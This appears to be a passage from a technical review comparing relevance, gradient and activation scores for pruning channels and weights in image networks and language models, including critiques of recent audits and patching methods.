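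An experiment could settle much of this by averaging activation times the gradient of the logit exactly as the 2024 study averaged relevance. In a ReLU network, the result should match that of the epsilon rule, except for small differences from rounding and $\varepsilon$.

### LRP against Wanda in language models

For convolutional networks, ten reference images per class appear to be enough. Hatefi and colleagues confirmed this on ResNet-18, where using fewer images lowered the achievable pruning rate and using more did not raise it further. The number of images made no visible difference for the vision transformer, while language models needed far more data.

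In their 2025 paper on language models, Hatefi and colleagues used LRP with the epsilon rule to remove half of the individual weights in each row, without retraining. They compared the result with Wanda and with pruning by weight size. They used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4 as reference samples and repeated the test with three such sets. The table gives perplexity on WikiText2, followed by average accuracy over seven tasks.

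| Method | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
| Weight size | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

Wanda and LRP both did far better than weight size, especially on Llama-3-8B. Wanda was slightly ahead on every measure except the perplexity of Llama-3-8B, where the difference is within the error. These figures are for single weights, so they don't show which method would rank whole channels better.

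The formulas help explain why the results are so close. For the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, LRP's score is the relevance that passes along that connection. Over $n$ tokens and ignoring $\varepsilon$, its absolute average is

$$|w_{ij}|\,\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t a_{i,t}\,\frac{R_{j,t}}{z_{j,t}}\right|,$$

while Wanda's score is $|w_{ij}|\sqrt{\sum_t a_{i,t}^2}$. On a single token, $R_j/z_j$ is the same for every weight in the row, so both methods rank the row's weights by the size of $a_i w_{ij}$. Over many tokens, LRP gives more weight to tokens where unit $j$ matters for the output, and it lets positive and negative terms cancel. Wanda does neither.

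This probably also explains why LRP needs more data, since a sum of terms with opposite signs needs more samples to stabilize than a sum of squares. Hatefi and colleagues found that Wanda's scores had much the same distribution with one sequence as with 128, while LRP's varied. With 8,192 sequences, LRP's perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, slightly better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128. They couldn't test Wanda on more than 1,024 sequences because its software ran out of memory.

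LRP's small gain took a lot of computation. On TinyLlama, LRP needs about five seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory per sequence, compared with one second and five gigabytes for Wanda. Scoring 8,192 sequences with LRP would take more than 11 hours, while Wanda needs about two minutes for 128. For general compression, Wanda is more practical.

### General and task-specific samples

LRP had a clearer advantage when the samples came from a single task. Hatefi and colleagues looked for the parts that OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, uses to identify an indirect object. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They scored the model's components on sets of 128 such sentences, removed the lowest-scoring ones first, and measured how many they could remove before the model could no longer do the task.

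At their best settings, both LRP and Wanda found smaller working sets of weights than gradients or activations did, and LRP's were the smallest. LRP was also better than the other three methods at selecting whole channels in the dense blocks. Wanda worked best when ranking weights within a row, and LRP when ranking them across the whole model. This fits the formulas above, because LRP's factor $R_j/z_j$, which Wanda lacks, connects each row to the output and makes weights from different rows comparable.

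All the methods did badly on attention heads. Hatefi and colleagues conclude that the task needs all of OPT's heads working together. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for two Llama models, in which attention could be pruned much more heavily than the dense blocks on the same kind of task. Its method learned which components to keep instead of ranking them by an attribution score. The models may differ, but OPT may also have dispensable heads that the scores did not identify.

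The researchers also combined general and task-specific samples to remove unwanted behaviour. They scored each component of OPT-125M once on 128 general texts and once on 93 prompts that had led to highly toxic replies, and subtracted the second score from the first:

$$R_k^{\text{diff}} = R_k^{\text{general}} - R_k^{\text{toxic}}.$$

The researchers then deleted the components with the lowest difference. The sign is essential here because they wanted components that promote toxic replies without helping on ordinary text. Removing 100 channels, about 0.3% of those in the first layers of the dense blocks, lowered average toxicity without raising perplexity on WikiText2, though the effect varied between prompts. The researchers measured toxicity on the same prompts they used to choose the channels, so the results may overstate the benefit on new prompts.

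No set of reference samples is entirely general. Kurz, Chen and Flek (2026) point out in *On the limitations of language-targeted pruning* that earlier work on pruning language models mainly used English text, even though many people use the models in other languages.

The choice of output to explain can matter as much as the choice of samples. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the final answer token, an obvious target to explain, saturates in every such model tested, and that pruning by the resulting scores made reasoning accuracy collapse. Presumably the written steps have already settled the answer, so channels that read it from those steps score higher than channels that worked it out. Perplexity barely changed, so checking perplexity alone would have missed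 the damage.

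## Do the scores predict the damage done by removing a channel?

Accuracy after pruning is an indirect test of a score, because many different selections of channels can leave a network equally accurate. A more direct test measures the damage from removing channels and compares it with the score's prediction. In image networks, a gradient score predicted the damage from removing single filters very well. In several language models, replacing gradients with LRP coefficients gave better predictions of the damage from removing whole blocks. But when researchers deleted large groups of rows from language models in 2026, rows selected using LRP did no better than random rows from the same layers.

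### One channel at a time

The simplest test is to remove each channel on its own, measure the damage, and correlate the damage with the scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orderings of the channels. Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves and is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line.

In the four-unit layer, deleting unit A, B, C or D on the input (1, 2) changes the output by 0, 6, 3 or 2 respectively, in absolute value. The units' L1 norms are 5, 1, 2 and 3, which rank them in the reverse order, so the Spearman correlation between L1 norm and output change is −1. Activation times gradient ranks the units in the same order as the output change, giving a correlation of 1.

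Molchanov and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on three classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured the squared change in loss from removing each filter, using a few thousand images. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each score and these measurements, first with all layers ranked together and then as an average of the correlations within each layer.

| Network | Taylor score, 2019 version | Taylor score, 2016 version | Weight norm (L2) |
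|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 / 0.870 | 0.287 / 0.586 | 0.587 / 0.651 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 0.999 / 0.974 | 0.968 / 0.581 | 0.812 / 0.603 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 / 0.849 | 0.472 / 0.699 | 0.300 / 0.737 |

The weight norm did predict the damage to some extent. On DenseNet-201, its correlation was 0.74 within layers but only 0.30 across them, which supports the practice of comparing norms only within a layer. The 2016 Taylor score did badly across the layers of both networks with skip connections. This fits the suggestion that layer-by-layer normalisation worsened the Taylor score's results on ResNets when Yeom and colleagues compared it with LRP.

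The 2019 score's correlation also depended on where the score was computed. In a ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution of each block fell from 0.955 to 0.275 when Molchanov and colleagues computed the score before the batch normalisation instead of after it.

A gradient can predict these changes well because removing one filter among thousands usually changes the loss very little. It is less reliable when many filters are removed, since each removal changes how much the others matter. On ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, a ranking computed once did clearly worse than one recomputed after every step. On ResNet-101, removing 10,000 filters at once and then fine-tuning gave an error 0.68 percentage points higher than removing them gradually.

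A high correlation doesn't guarantee good pruning either. On ResNet-18, the scores from Optimal Brain Damage, the older method based on second derivatives, had a correlation of 0.90 with measured damage, but the method pruned the network poorly. Molchanov and colleagues squared the scores to compute the correlation, but the method prunes by signed scores. It therefore started with the filters whose removal was predicted to lower the loss most, and deleting those made the network unstable.

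When there are few units to test, an engineer can decide what to prune by measuring the damage from removing each one, without using a relevance score. Llama-3-8B, for example, has only 1,024 attention heads. The method in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* masks each head in turn on a small set of reasoning problems and uses the drop in performance to decide which of the head's weights to prune. At 20% sparsity, this raised accuracy on a science test by up to 61% relative to Wanda. The method was less successful at 50% sparsity, where its coarse scores for the dense blocks limited its performance.

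### Replacing an activation instead of deleting it

Researchers who look for circuits often use activation patching. They run a language model on two similar prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in output. The model itself produced the inserted value, so it is less artificial than zero.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so many researchers estimate the effect with a gradient instead. This is called attribution patching. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ the replacement and $M$ the output, the estimate is

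$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

With $a' = 0$, this is activation times gradient with the sign reversed, so it estimates the effect of deletion.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied how far such estimates are off. With $\delta = a'-a$, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. They found that the error comes mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network and hardly at all from the component's own activation function. The curvature of that function had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature that mattered.

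The four-unit layer shows the same problem. Its output is linear in B's activation, but the loss is not linear in the output. On (1, 2), the gradient predicts that deleting B will raise the loss by 0.0055, but the true rise is 0.31. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.022. Dividing the change into five equal steps and making a second-order estimate at each gives a total of 0.27.

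Zhang and Wang propose this kind of stepwise correction. They measured errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects. The plain gradient's error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. Five steps reduced the error from 18% to 3% on a task in which GPT-2 had to pick the right name, but only from 53% to 49% on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B.

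### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tried a different correction, which needs no extra steps. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = (a'-a)\cdot\rho, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{R_k}{a_k}.$$

The coefficient is a channel's relevance per unit of activation. In a ReLU network under the basic rule, it would equal the gradient. In GPT-2, it differs from the gradient in two ways. LRP treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a fixed number, and it passes relevance through the smooth activation function in proportion to $f(z)/z$ instead of the slope. Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so any improvement on GPT-2 comes from these two changes.

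The method was tested on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name the person receiving something. The second prompt in each pair was the first with the two names swapped, and the output was the difference between the names' logits. The table gives Pearson's correlation between each estimate and the effect measured by activation patching.

| Component and method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
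|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-block outputs, gradient | 0.195 | 0.551 | 0.006 |
| Dense-block outputs, RelP | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.956 |
| Residual stream, gradient | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| Residual stream, RelP | 0.968 | 0.884 | 0.853 |
| Attention outputs, gradient | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.461 |
| Attention outputs, RelP | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.965 |

The gain was largest for the dense blocks. For attention, the gradient was already accurate in the two smaller models and slightly better than RelP in the smallest. RelP also improved on the gradient in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, but its correlation for dense blocks was only 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the gradient.

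Pearson's correlation depends heavily on the largest values, so a bad estimate for one important block can greatly reduce it. The first dense block of GPT-2 small has a large effect on this task, and the gradient estimates that effect poorly. A rise from 0.195 to 0.992 could therefore come mostly from correcting a few estimates.

Jafari and colleagues also scored whole components rather than single channels. They summed the estimates over all the dimensions of a component's output, so errors for individual dimensions may have cancelled out.

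Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to single channels in the dense blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, on a task where the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs. They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the channels, then kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their mean activations.

About 200 channels were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form on new sentences. Fixing only those 200 at their means removed nearly all of that preference. In almost every comparison, RelP found smaller sets of channels that were enough than integrated gradients did, and it used one backward pass instead of ten.

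This is the most direct evidence that relevance scores can pick out the channels behind a particular behaviour. But it covers the highest-scoring channels on a narrow task, and an engineer who prunes needs to know about the lowest-scoring ones. Even for interpretation, researchers may want to check the result. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, uses RelP only to generate hypotheses about which neurons matter.

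### Deleting from both ends of a ranking

An experimenter can test a ranking as a whole by comparing the damage from removing channels at each end. One copy of the network loses its lowest-scoring channels (least-relevant-first removal), and another loses the same number of its highest-scoring channels (most-relevant-first removal).

A common objection is that deleting many channels gives later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. The network's output may then get worse even if the deleted channels carried nothing useful. Retraining after the deletion removes much of this effect, but it also hides some of the damage that the test is meant to measure.

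Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, answer the objection by comparing the two ends of the ranking. They define a validity gap,

$$\text{Gap} = \text{PPL}_{\text{most relevant removed}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{least relevant removed}},$$

where PPL is perplexity. Both copies lose the same number of channels, so they argue that the general shock of deletion cancels and only the effect of which channels went remains. As a check, they also delete channels at random. A random ranking has no real top or bottom, so its gap should be near zero.

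This rules out the number of deletions as the sole explanation for the result. But the shock cancels fully only if it is the same at both ends of the ranking and simply adds to the other damage, and neither is guaranteed. The two ends may lie in different layers, and deletions in an early layer disturb everything after it. A stricter control deletes the same number of channels from each layer as the score does, but picks them at random within the layer. Any advantage over this control must come from the choice of channels within layers.

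Even this control doesn't rule out the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, in which the replacement value itself does the harm.

### Seven rankings of five language models

Eswar and colleagues tested seven ways of ranking the rows of the weight matrices in five language models. They included the matrices in both the attention and the dense blocks, for a total of 1,376,256 rows in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked all of a model's rows together, set the chosen rows to zero in one step and did not retrain the model.

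The rankings were random order, mean absolute weight, mean absolute activation, a version of Wanda summed over each row, LRP with the *AttnLRP* rules, integrated gradients with 16 steps, and a "consensus" ranking that averages the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients. The scores that need data used 128 samples of up to 128 tokens from WikiText-2. The table gives perplexity on other WikiText-2 text after removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows.

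| Ranking | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Random | 548,318 | 101,662 | 762,286 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Weight size | 364,252 | 48,289 | 1.05 million | 7.4 million | 316,743 |
| Wanda, summed per row | 359,248 | 347,227 | 360,083 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Mean activation | 93,828 | 89,751 | 139,874 | 65,913 | 188 million |
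| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 97.8 | 229 | 135 |
| Consensus | 149 | 120 | 66.1 | 187 | 141 |

LRP and integrated gradients did far better than the other single scores on every model. LRP did better than integrated gradients on the two smallest models and worse on the three larger ones.

The very large perplexities show little except that the model no longer works. Llama-3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Mean activation's 139,874 and row-summed Wanda's 360,083 are both worse than that, and the difference between them probably means nothing.

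A perplexity of 830 is also very bad. The intact Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.1% on eight language and reasoning tasks. After losing 30% of its rows, it scored 29.2% with LRP, 31.6% with random deletion and 38.3% with integrated gradients. Random guessing would do about as well as the first two.

At 10% removal, the scores are easier to compare because some of the pruned models still work:

| Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
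|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Random | 31.3% | 31.6% | 37.5% |
| Wanda, summed per row | 27.8% | 28.2% | 69.2% |
| Mean activation | 27.7% | 27.8% | 69.2% |
| LRP | 32.5% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 58.4% | 58.9% | 65.2% |

LRP was clearly better than random deletion on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B but barely better on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma, mean activation and row-summed Wanda did best at 10% removal. Removing the rows they selected did not change accuracy or perplexity, so those rows evidently did nothing on this text. But at 15% removal, Gemma's perplexity was 71 with LRP, 680 with mean activation and about 15,100 with Wanda.

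Random deletion does so much harm partly because each channel in these models' dense blocks depends on two rows. The channel's activation is the product of the two rows' outputs, so deleting either row silences it. Removing 30% of the rows at random therefore silences about 51% of the channels. With a ranking that places each channel's two rows next to each other, removing 30% of the rows can silence only 30% of the channels.

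### The validity gap is mostly noise from broken models

The validity gap is the difference between two perplexities. The larger one comes from a model that has lost its most important rows, and it is so much larger that the smaller one barely affects the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, the gap is 1.40 million for integrated gradients and 790,875 for mean activation, which makes the first score look less than twice as good as the second. Yet their perplexities after removing the lowest-ranked rows differ by a factor of about 1,400.

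The gap is noisy. A random ranking has an expected gap of zero, but the measured gap was −116,854 on Llama-3.1-8B and −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B. Row-summed Wanda's gap of −9.8 million on Qwen3-8B could therefore easily be chance, although Eswar and colleagues describe the method as inverted there because of it.

Some of this noise seems to come from a small number of critical rows. Two sets of random deletions removed 5% of the rows of Llama-3.1-8B. Mean perplexity over three seeds was 101 for one set and 5,647 for the other, presumably because some seeds deleted critical rows.

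Removing the most relevant rows first is also more informative at 5%. Deleting the top 5% of rows raised perplexity to about 611,000 with LRP, 653,000 with integrated gradients and 715,000 with mean activation. Mean activation was therefore as good as the attribution scores at finding rows that Llama-3.1-8B depends on. Its failure was that it also gave low scores to rows the model depends on.

### Did LRP choose the right rows or the right layers?

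Eswar and colleagues ran the layer-matched control on two models. This control deletes the same number of rows from each weight matrix as pruning by score does, but the rows are chosen at random. The table gives perplexity at 30% removal.

| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Lowest-ranked by integrated gradients | 97.8 | 229 |
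| Random rows, as many per layer as integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random rows from the whole model | 762,286 | 7.2 million |

On both models, removing random rows did slightly less damage than removing the rows LRP had chosen from the same layers. LRP's large advantage over ordinary random deletion can therefore come entirely from how many rows it takes from each layer. By contrast, removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients did far less damage than removing random rows from the same layers, with perplexity lower by a factor of 13 on Llama and 14 on Qwen.

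Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the consensus ranking and correctly conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain that ranking's success, but they don't draw attention to how LRP compares with its own control. They give only one figure for each control, so the results don't establish that LRP is worse than random selection within layers, though they also give no sign that it was better.

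The result is more surprising because LRP should have had an advantage. *AttnLRP* splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so a channel's two rows should get about the same score and LRP should tend to delete them together. Deleting the same number of rows at random would silence more channels, because it wouldn't tend to remove both rows of a channel.

LRP may do better at lower pruning rates, where the models still work, but the audit includes layer-matched controls for language modelling only at 30% pruning. In the other half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues deleted rows to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests. Deleting the rows selected with LRP worked far better than deleting random rows from the same layers.

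They also deleted only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients ranked in the lowest 30%, which left perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B at 10.7, almost the same as for the intact model. Deleting the rows that LRP alone ranked this low gave 28.0, compared with 66.1 for the consensus ranking. They take this as a sign that disagreement between the two scores carries a stronger causal signal than agreement.

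But these selections are probably smaller than 30%. About two thirds of the rows in the lowest 30% are the same in both rankings, so the shared rows should make up about 20% of the model and the rows that are low only in the LRP ranking about 10%. Removing 10% of the model by the consensus ranking gives a perplexity of 16.2, which is better than 28.0. Unless Eswar and colleagues topped up the smaller selections to 30%, the comparison favours removing rows that are low in both rankings.

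### A version of Wanda that Wanda's design avoids

Wanda is designed to compare single weights within a row. Eswar and colleagues needed one number per row, so they added up Wanda's scores over each row's inputs and compared the sums across the whole model. The audit's figures therefore don't show how well Wanda works as designed.

These sums depend on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each row of the last matrix in a dense block has 14,336 inputs, while rows of the other matrices have 4,096. The typical size of the inputs also varies from layer to layer. Pruning rows by ranking these sums across all layers could therefore remove most of one layer and almost nothing from another, regardless of what the rows do.

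The audit's layer profiles are some evidence for this. Weight size and row-summed Wanda score late layers highest, so they delete disproportionately many rows from earlier layers. LRP and integrated gradients concentrate their scores in the early and middle layers. Over all the rows of Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation with Wanda is −0.43 for LRP and −0.58 for integrated gradients, so both tend to give low ranks to rows that Wanda ranks high.

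Eswar and colleagues didn't run a layer-matched control for weight size, Wanda or mean activation, or test these scores within layers. In Molchanov and colleagues' experiment on DenseNet-201, the weight norm predicted the damage much better within layers than across them, and something similar may be true here. A fairer comparison would fix the number of rows to remove from each layer and use each score to choose among the same candidates.

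### Reproducible rankings can be wrong

Researchers sometimes judge a score by whether it gives the same ranking on different samples, which takes much less work than removing channels. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings of Llama-3.1-8B's rows from 8 samples with rankings from 128. The table also gives the share of the lowest-ranked 30% of rows that was the same in both, calculated from the overlaps they report.

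| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 vs. 128 samples | Lowest 30% unchanged | Perplexity at 30% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed per row | 0.9998 | 99% | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 97% | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 86% | 97.8 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 78% | 830 |

Removing channels according to the two most reproducible rankings did the most damage, and the pattern was the same on Qwen3-8B. A weight norm uses no samples, so its ranking is perfectly reproducible whether or not it is right. The summed version of Wanda depends mostly on the weights and on stable differences in input size, which can be measured with eight samples.

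Instability can still be a warning, because if a ranking changes a lot with the samples, some of its versions must be wrong. Of the two attribution scores, integrated gradients was more reproducible on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and removing channels according to it did less damage.

LRP's perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B at 10% removal showed no steady trend as the audit raised the number of samples from 8 to 128. It was 143, 226, 124, 132 and then 219. LRP might still have done better with more data. The audit's 128 short samples contain at most 16,384 tokens, a sixteenth of what Hatefi and colleagues used in their standard comparison with Wanda, and LRP improved further when they tested it with far more data.

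## Why can a channel be relevant and still be dispensable?

A channel can help produce an output and still do no damage when it is removed, if another channel makes up for the loss. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with two inputs to a small network. The same calculation applies to two channels, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

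$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - h_1 - h_2).$$

For non-negative activations, this is the same function as the wheel network from the first section. The output rises with the sum of the two activations until it reaches 1, then stays there. When both activations are 1, removing either channel leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

| Quantity | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, or LRP's basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
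| Integrated gradients from zero, or the Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop in output on removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LRP assigns zero relevance to both channels because the ReLU between them and the output receives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ and is inactive. No relevance passes through it, so LRP attributes the whole output to the constant 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also count cases where one channel is weak or absent and the other affects the output.

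*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives a single-input version of this example, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The gradient there is flat, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the input matters. With two channels, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so the flat gradient isn't the only problem.

An engineer who ranks channels by LRP or by single removal would put $h_1$ and $h_2$ at the bottom and delete both. Ranking by credit, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value do, has a different weakness. Suppose a third channel adds 0.4 to the output on its own. It has less credit than $h_1$ or $h_2$, so an engineer deleting one channel would choose it and lose 0.4, although deleting $h_1$ would lose nothing. For deleting two channels, ranking by credit gives the best choice, the third channel and either $h_1$ or $h_2$. Ranking by single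 removal finds the best single channel to delete, but for two channels it picks $h_1$ and $h_2$, the worst pair.

LRP's scores also depend on how the network is written. The wheel network uses two ReLU units to compute a function that another version computes with one. Both units are active when a picture contains a wheel. The basic rule still gives each channel zero, but z-plus gives each channel 0.5 because it ignores the unit that lowers the output. In the version with one ReLU, z-plus gives all the relevance to the constant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes the same objection to LRP with another pair of equivalent networks.

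### Removing redundant parts together

Trained networks can behave like the two-channel example. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Each network had 20 parts, with four attention heads and one dense block in each of four layers. Ye ranked the parts by the size of their weights' gradients and compared this ranking with the drop in accuracy when Ye fixed each part's output at its mean.

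Some parts had large gradients but did little damage when removed alone, lowering accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, the single removals slightly raised accuracy on average, while the joint removal lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, the drops were much closer, at 9 points for the single removals and 14 for the joint removal.

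Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but this compares the damage from removing several parts together with the average damage from removing one. The ten networks had an average of at least 3.5 such parts each. If the joint test removed all of them, the drops from removing each part alone would add up to about 11 points or more, and the joint damage would be at most about four times that sum.

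Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these parts. The joint test also supports the more favourable interpretation that the large gradients correctly marked something the network needed, but removing the parts one at a time failed to show it.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Removing two internal features linked to the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the effect predicted from removing each one alone, and removing three had 0.59 times the predicted effect. The paper also attributes this to redundancy.

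But redundancy in the two-channel example makes the joint damage larger than the sum of the separate damages. A joint effect smaller than the sum can arise when the output requires both channels. If $y = \min(h_1, h_2)$ and both activations are 1, removing either channel lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the joint effect is half the sum. The Geneformer ratios alone therefore don't establish that one feature could replace another.

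### Measuring relevance and replaceability separately

Safaai and colleagues tested how well a channel's relation to the task predicts whether the network can do without it. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with five random seeds each, and measured every channel on the same 5,000 training images.

They describe replaceability with two measures. Input capture is high for channels whose output varies a lot:

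$$I_X(i) = \tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{w_i^{\top}\Sigma_X w_i}{\sigma_0^2}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the channel's weight vector, $\Sigma_X$ the covariance of the layer's inputs, and $\sigma_0^2$ the median of $w_i^{\top}\Sigma_X w_i$ in that layer. Peer overlap measures how strongly the channel correlates with the other $N-1$ channels in its layer:

$$\bar R_X(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{ij}^2).$$

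A channel is hard to replace if it has high input capture and low peer overlap.

Task relevance uses the same formula as peer overlap, with the correlation $\rho_{T,i}$ between the channel's average activation on an image and the logit margin $T$:

$$I(T;Y_i) = -\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{T,i}^2).$$

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. A correlation of 0.5 gives a task relevance of 0.14, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83.

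Within layers of the trained networks, the rank correlation between input capture and task relevance averaged 0.012. Before training, it was 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. After ten passes through the data, it had fallen to 0.39 in ResNet-18 and 0.05 in VGG-16. In the networks that Safaai and colleagues tracked during training, it ended at 0.22 for ResNet-18, so some connection remained there, and at 0.02 for VGG-16. In a test on ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, it was 0.15.

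A simple linear model shows how input capture and task relevance could separate. A channel gains input capture by aligning its weights with the directions in which its inputs vary most. It gains task relevance by following the margin more closely relative to its overall variation. Training can therefore change one without the other. However, the actual training steps soon became almost perpendicular to both the direction that increases input capture and the one that increases task relevance, so this mechanism may not drive the change.

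The figure of 0.012 shows that how much a channel varies has little to do with how closely it follows the margin. It is less directly about replaceability than it may seem, because input capture doesn't involve the other channels. Peer overlap, which does, was also nearly unrelated to task relevance.

### Can other channels take over?

Even when another channel carries the same information, the network may need adjusting before it can use that channel as a replacement. Suppose a later layer computes $y = h_1 + h_2$ and the two activations are equal on every input. Deleting $h_1$ halves the output, but doubling the weight on $h_2$ restores it exactly. In the saturated network, no weight has to change. High peer overlap is therefore better evidence that a network could recover from a deletion, through fine-tuning or an adjustment to the next layer, than that the deletion would be harmless immediately.

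Experiments by Safaai and colleagues fit this distinction. They deleted 2,720 channels one at a time, without fine-tuning, and measured the rise in loss. Low input capture only weakly predicted a small rise in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.125. Adding a measure of how well a few other channels could reconstruct the deleted one raised the correlation to 0.171.

They then replaced each deleted channel with a weighted sum of eight others from its layer. Where deletion had raised the loss by more than 0.001, this substitute reduced the damage in 84% of cases. The median recovery was 69%, which shows that much of what a channel supplied was usually still available in its layer. The share of damage recovered correlated more strongly with the quality of the reconstruction (0.42) than with task relevance (0.23), which isn't surprising because a closer copy should work better.

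For pruning, they compared "local" scores, based on input capture and peer overlap, with scores based on task relevance. They removed between 10% and 95% of the channels, fine-tuned briefly, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against computation saved. The best local score beat the best task-relevance score by 8.0 points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. It was also better on all 11 other combinations of network and dataset.

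Part of the winning local method's lead on ResNet-18 may come from its use of gradients to decide how much to remove from each layer, rather than from replaceability. A simpler local score led the best task-relevance score there by only 1.9 points.

A second comparison, over a slightly narrower range of computation saved, included random deletion:

| Score | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
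| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best task-relevance score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |
| Weight norm | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Taylor score | 0.349 | 0.482 | 0.329 |

The local scores beat task relevance on every network, but on VGG-16 both did worse than random deletion, and the weight norm was the best single score. Safaai and colleagues suggest that the norm works on VGG-16 because a channel's output variance depends less on the direction of its weights there than in MobileNetV2, which would make the norm a good substitute for input capture. Their own measurements count against this explanation. In ResNet-18, direction matters even less and the norm follows input capture more closely, yet pruning by norm did far worse than random deletion.

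All the scores rank channels across the whole network, so some of these differences probably reflect how many channels each score removes from each layer. The results also depend on the short fine-tuning. In a separate test with ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, half of the channels were pruned by weight norm, and increasing the fine-tuning from 50 to 200 batches of images raised accuracy from 8.1% to 22.5%.

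Like the weight norm, input capture also depends on the arbitrary scale of the filters, because Safaai and colleagues measure it before batch normalisation.

The study applies to LRP only by analogy, because it measures task relevance as a channel's correlation with the logit margin, whereas LRP passes the output back through the network and assigns each channel a share. LRP gives zero relevance to a channel that later layers don't use, even if that channel follows the margin closely. It can also give a lot of relevance to a channel with a constant output, which has no correlation with the margin. The study did not test LRP, which might have predicted the damage better or worse than task relevance did.

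### Why rankings go out of date

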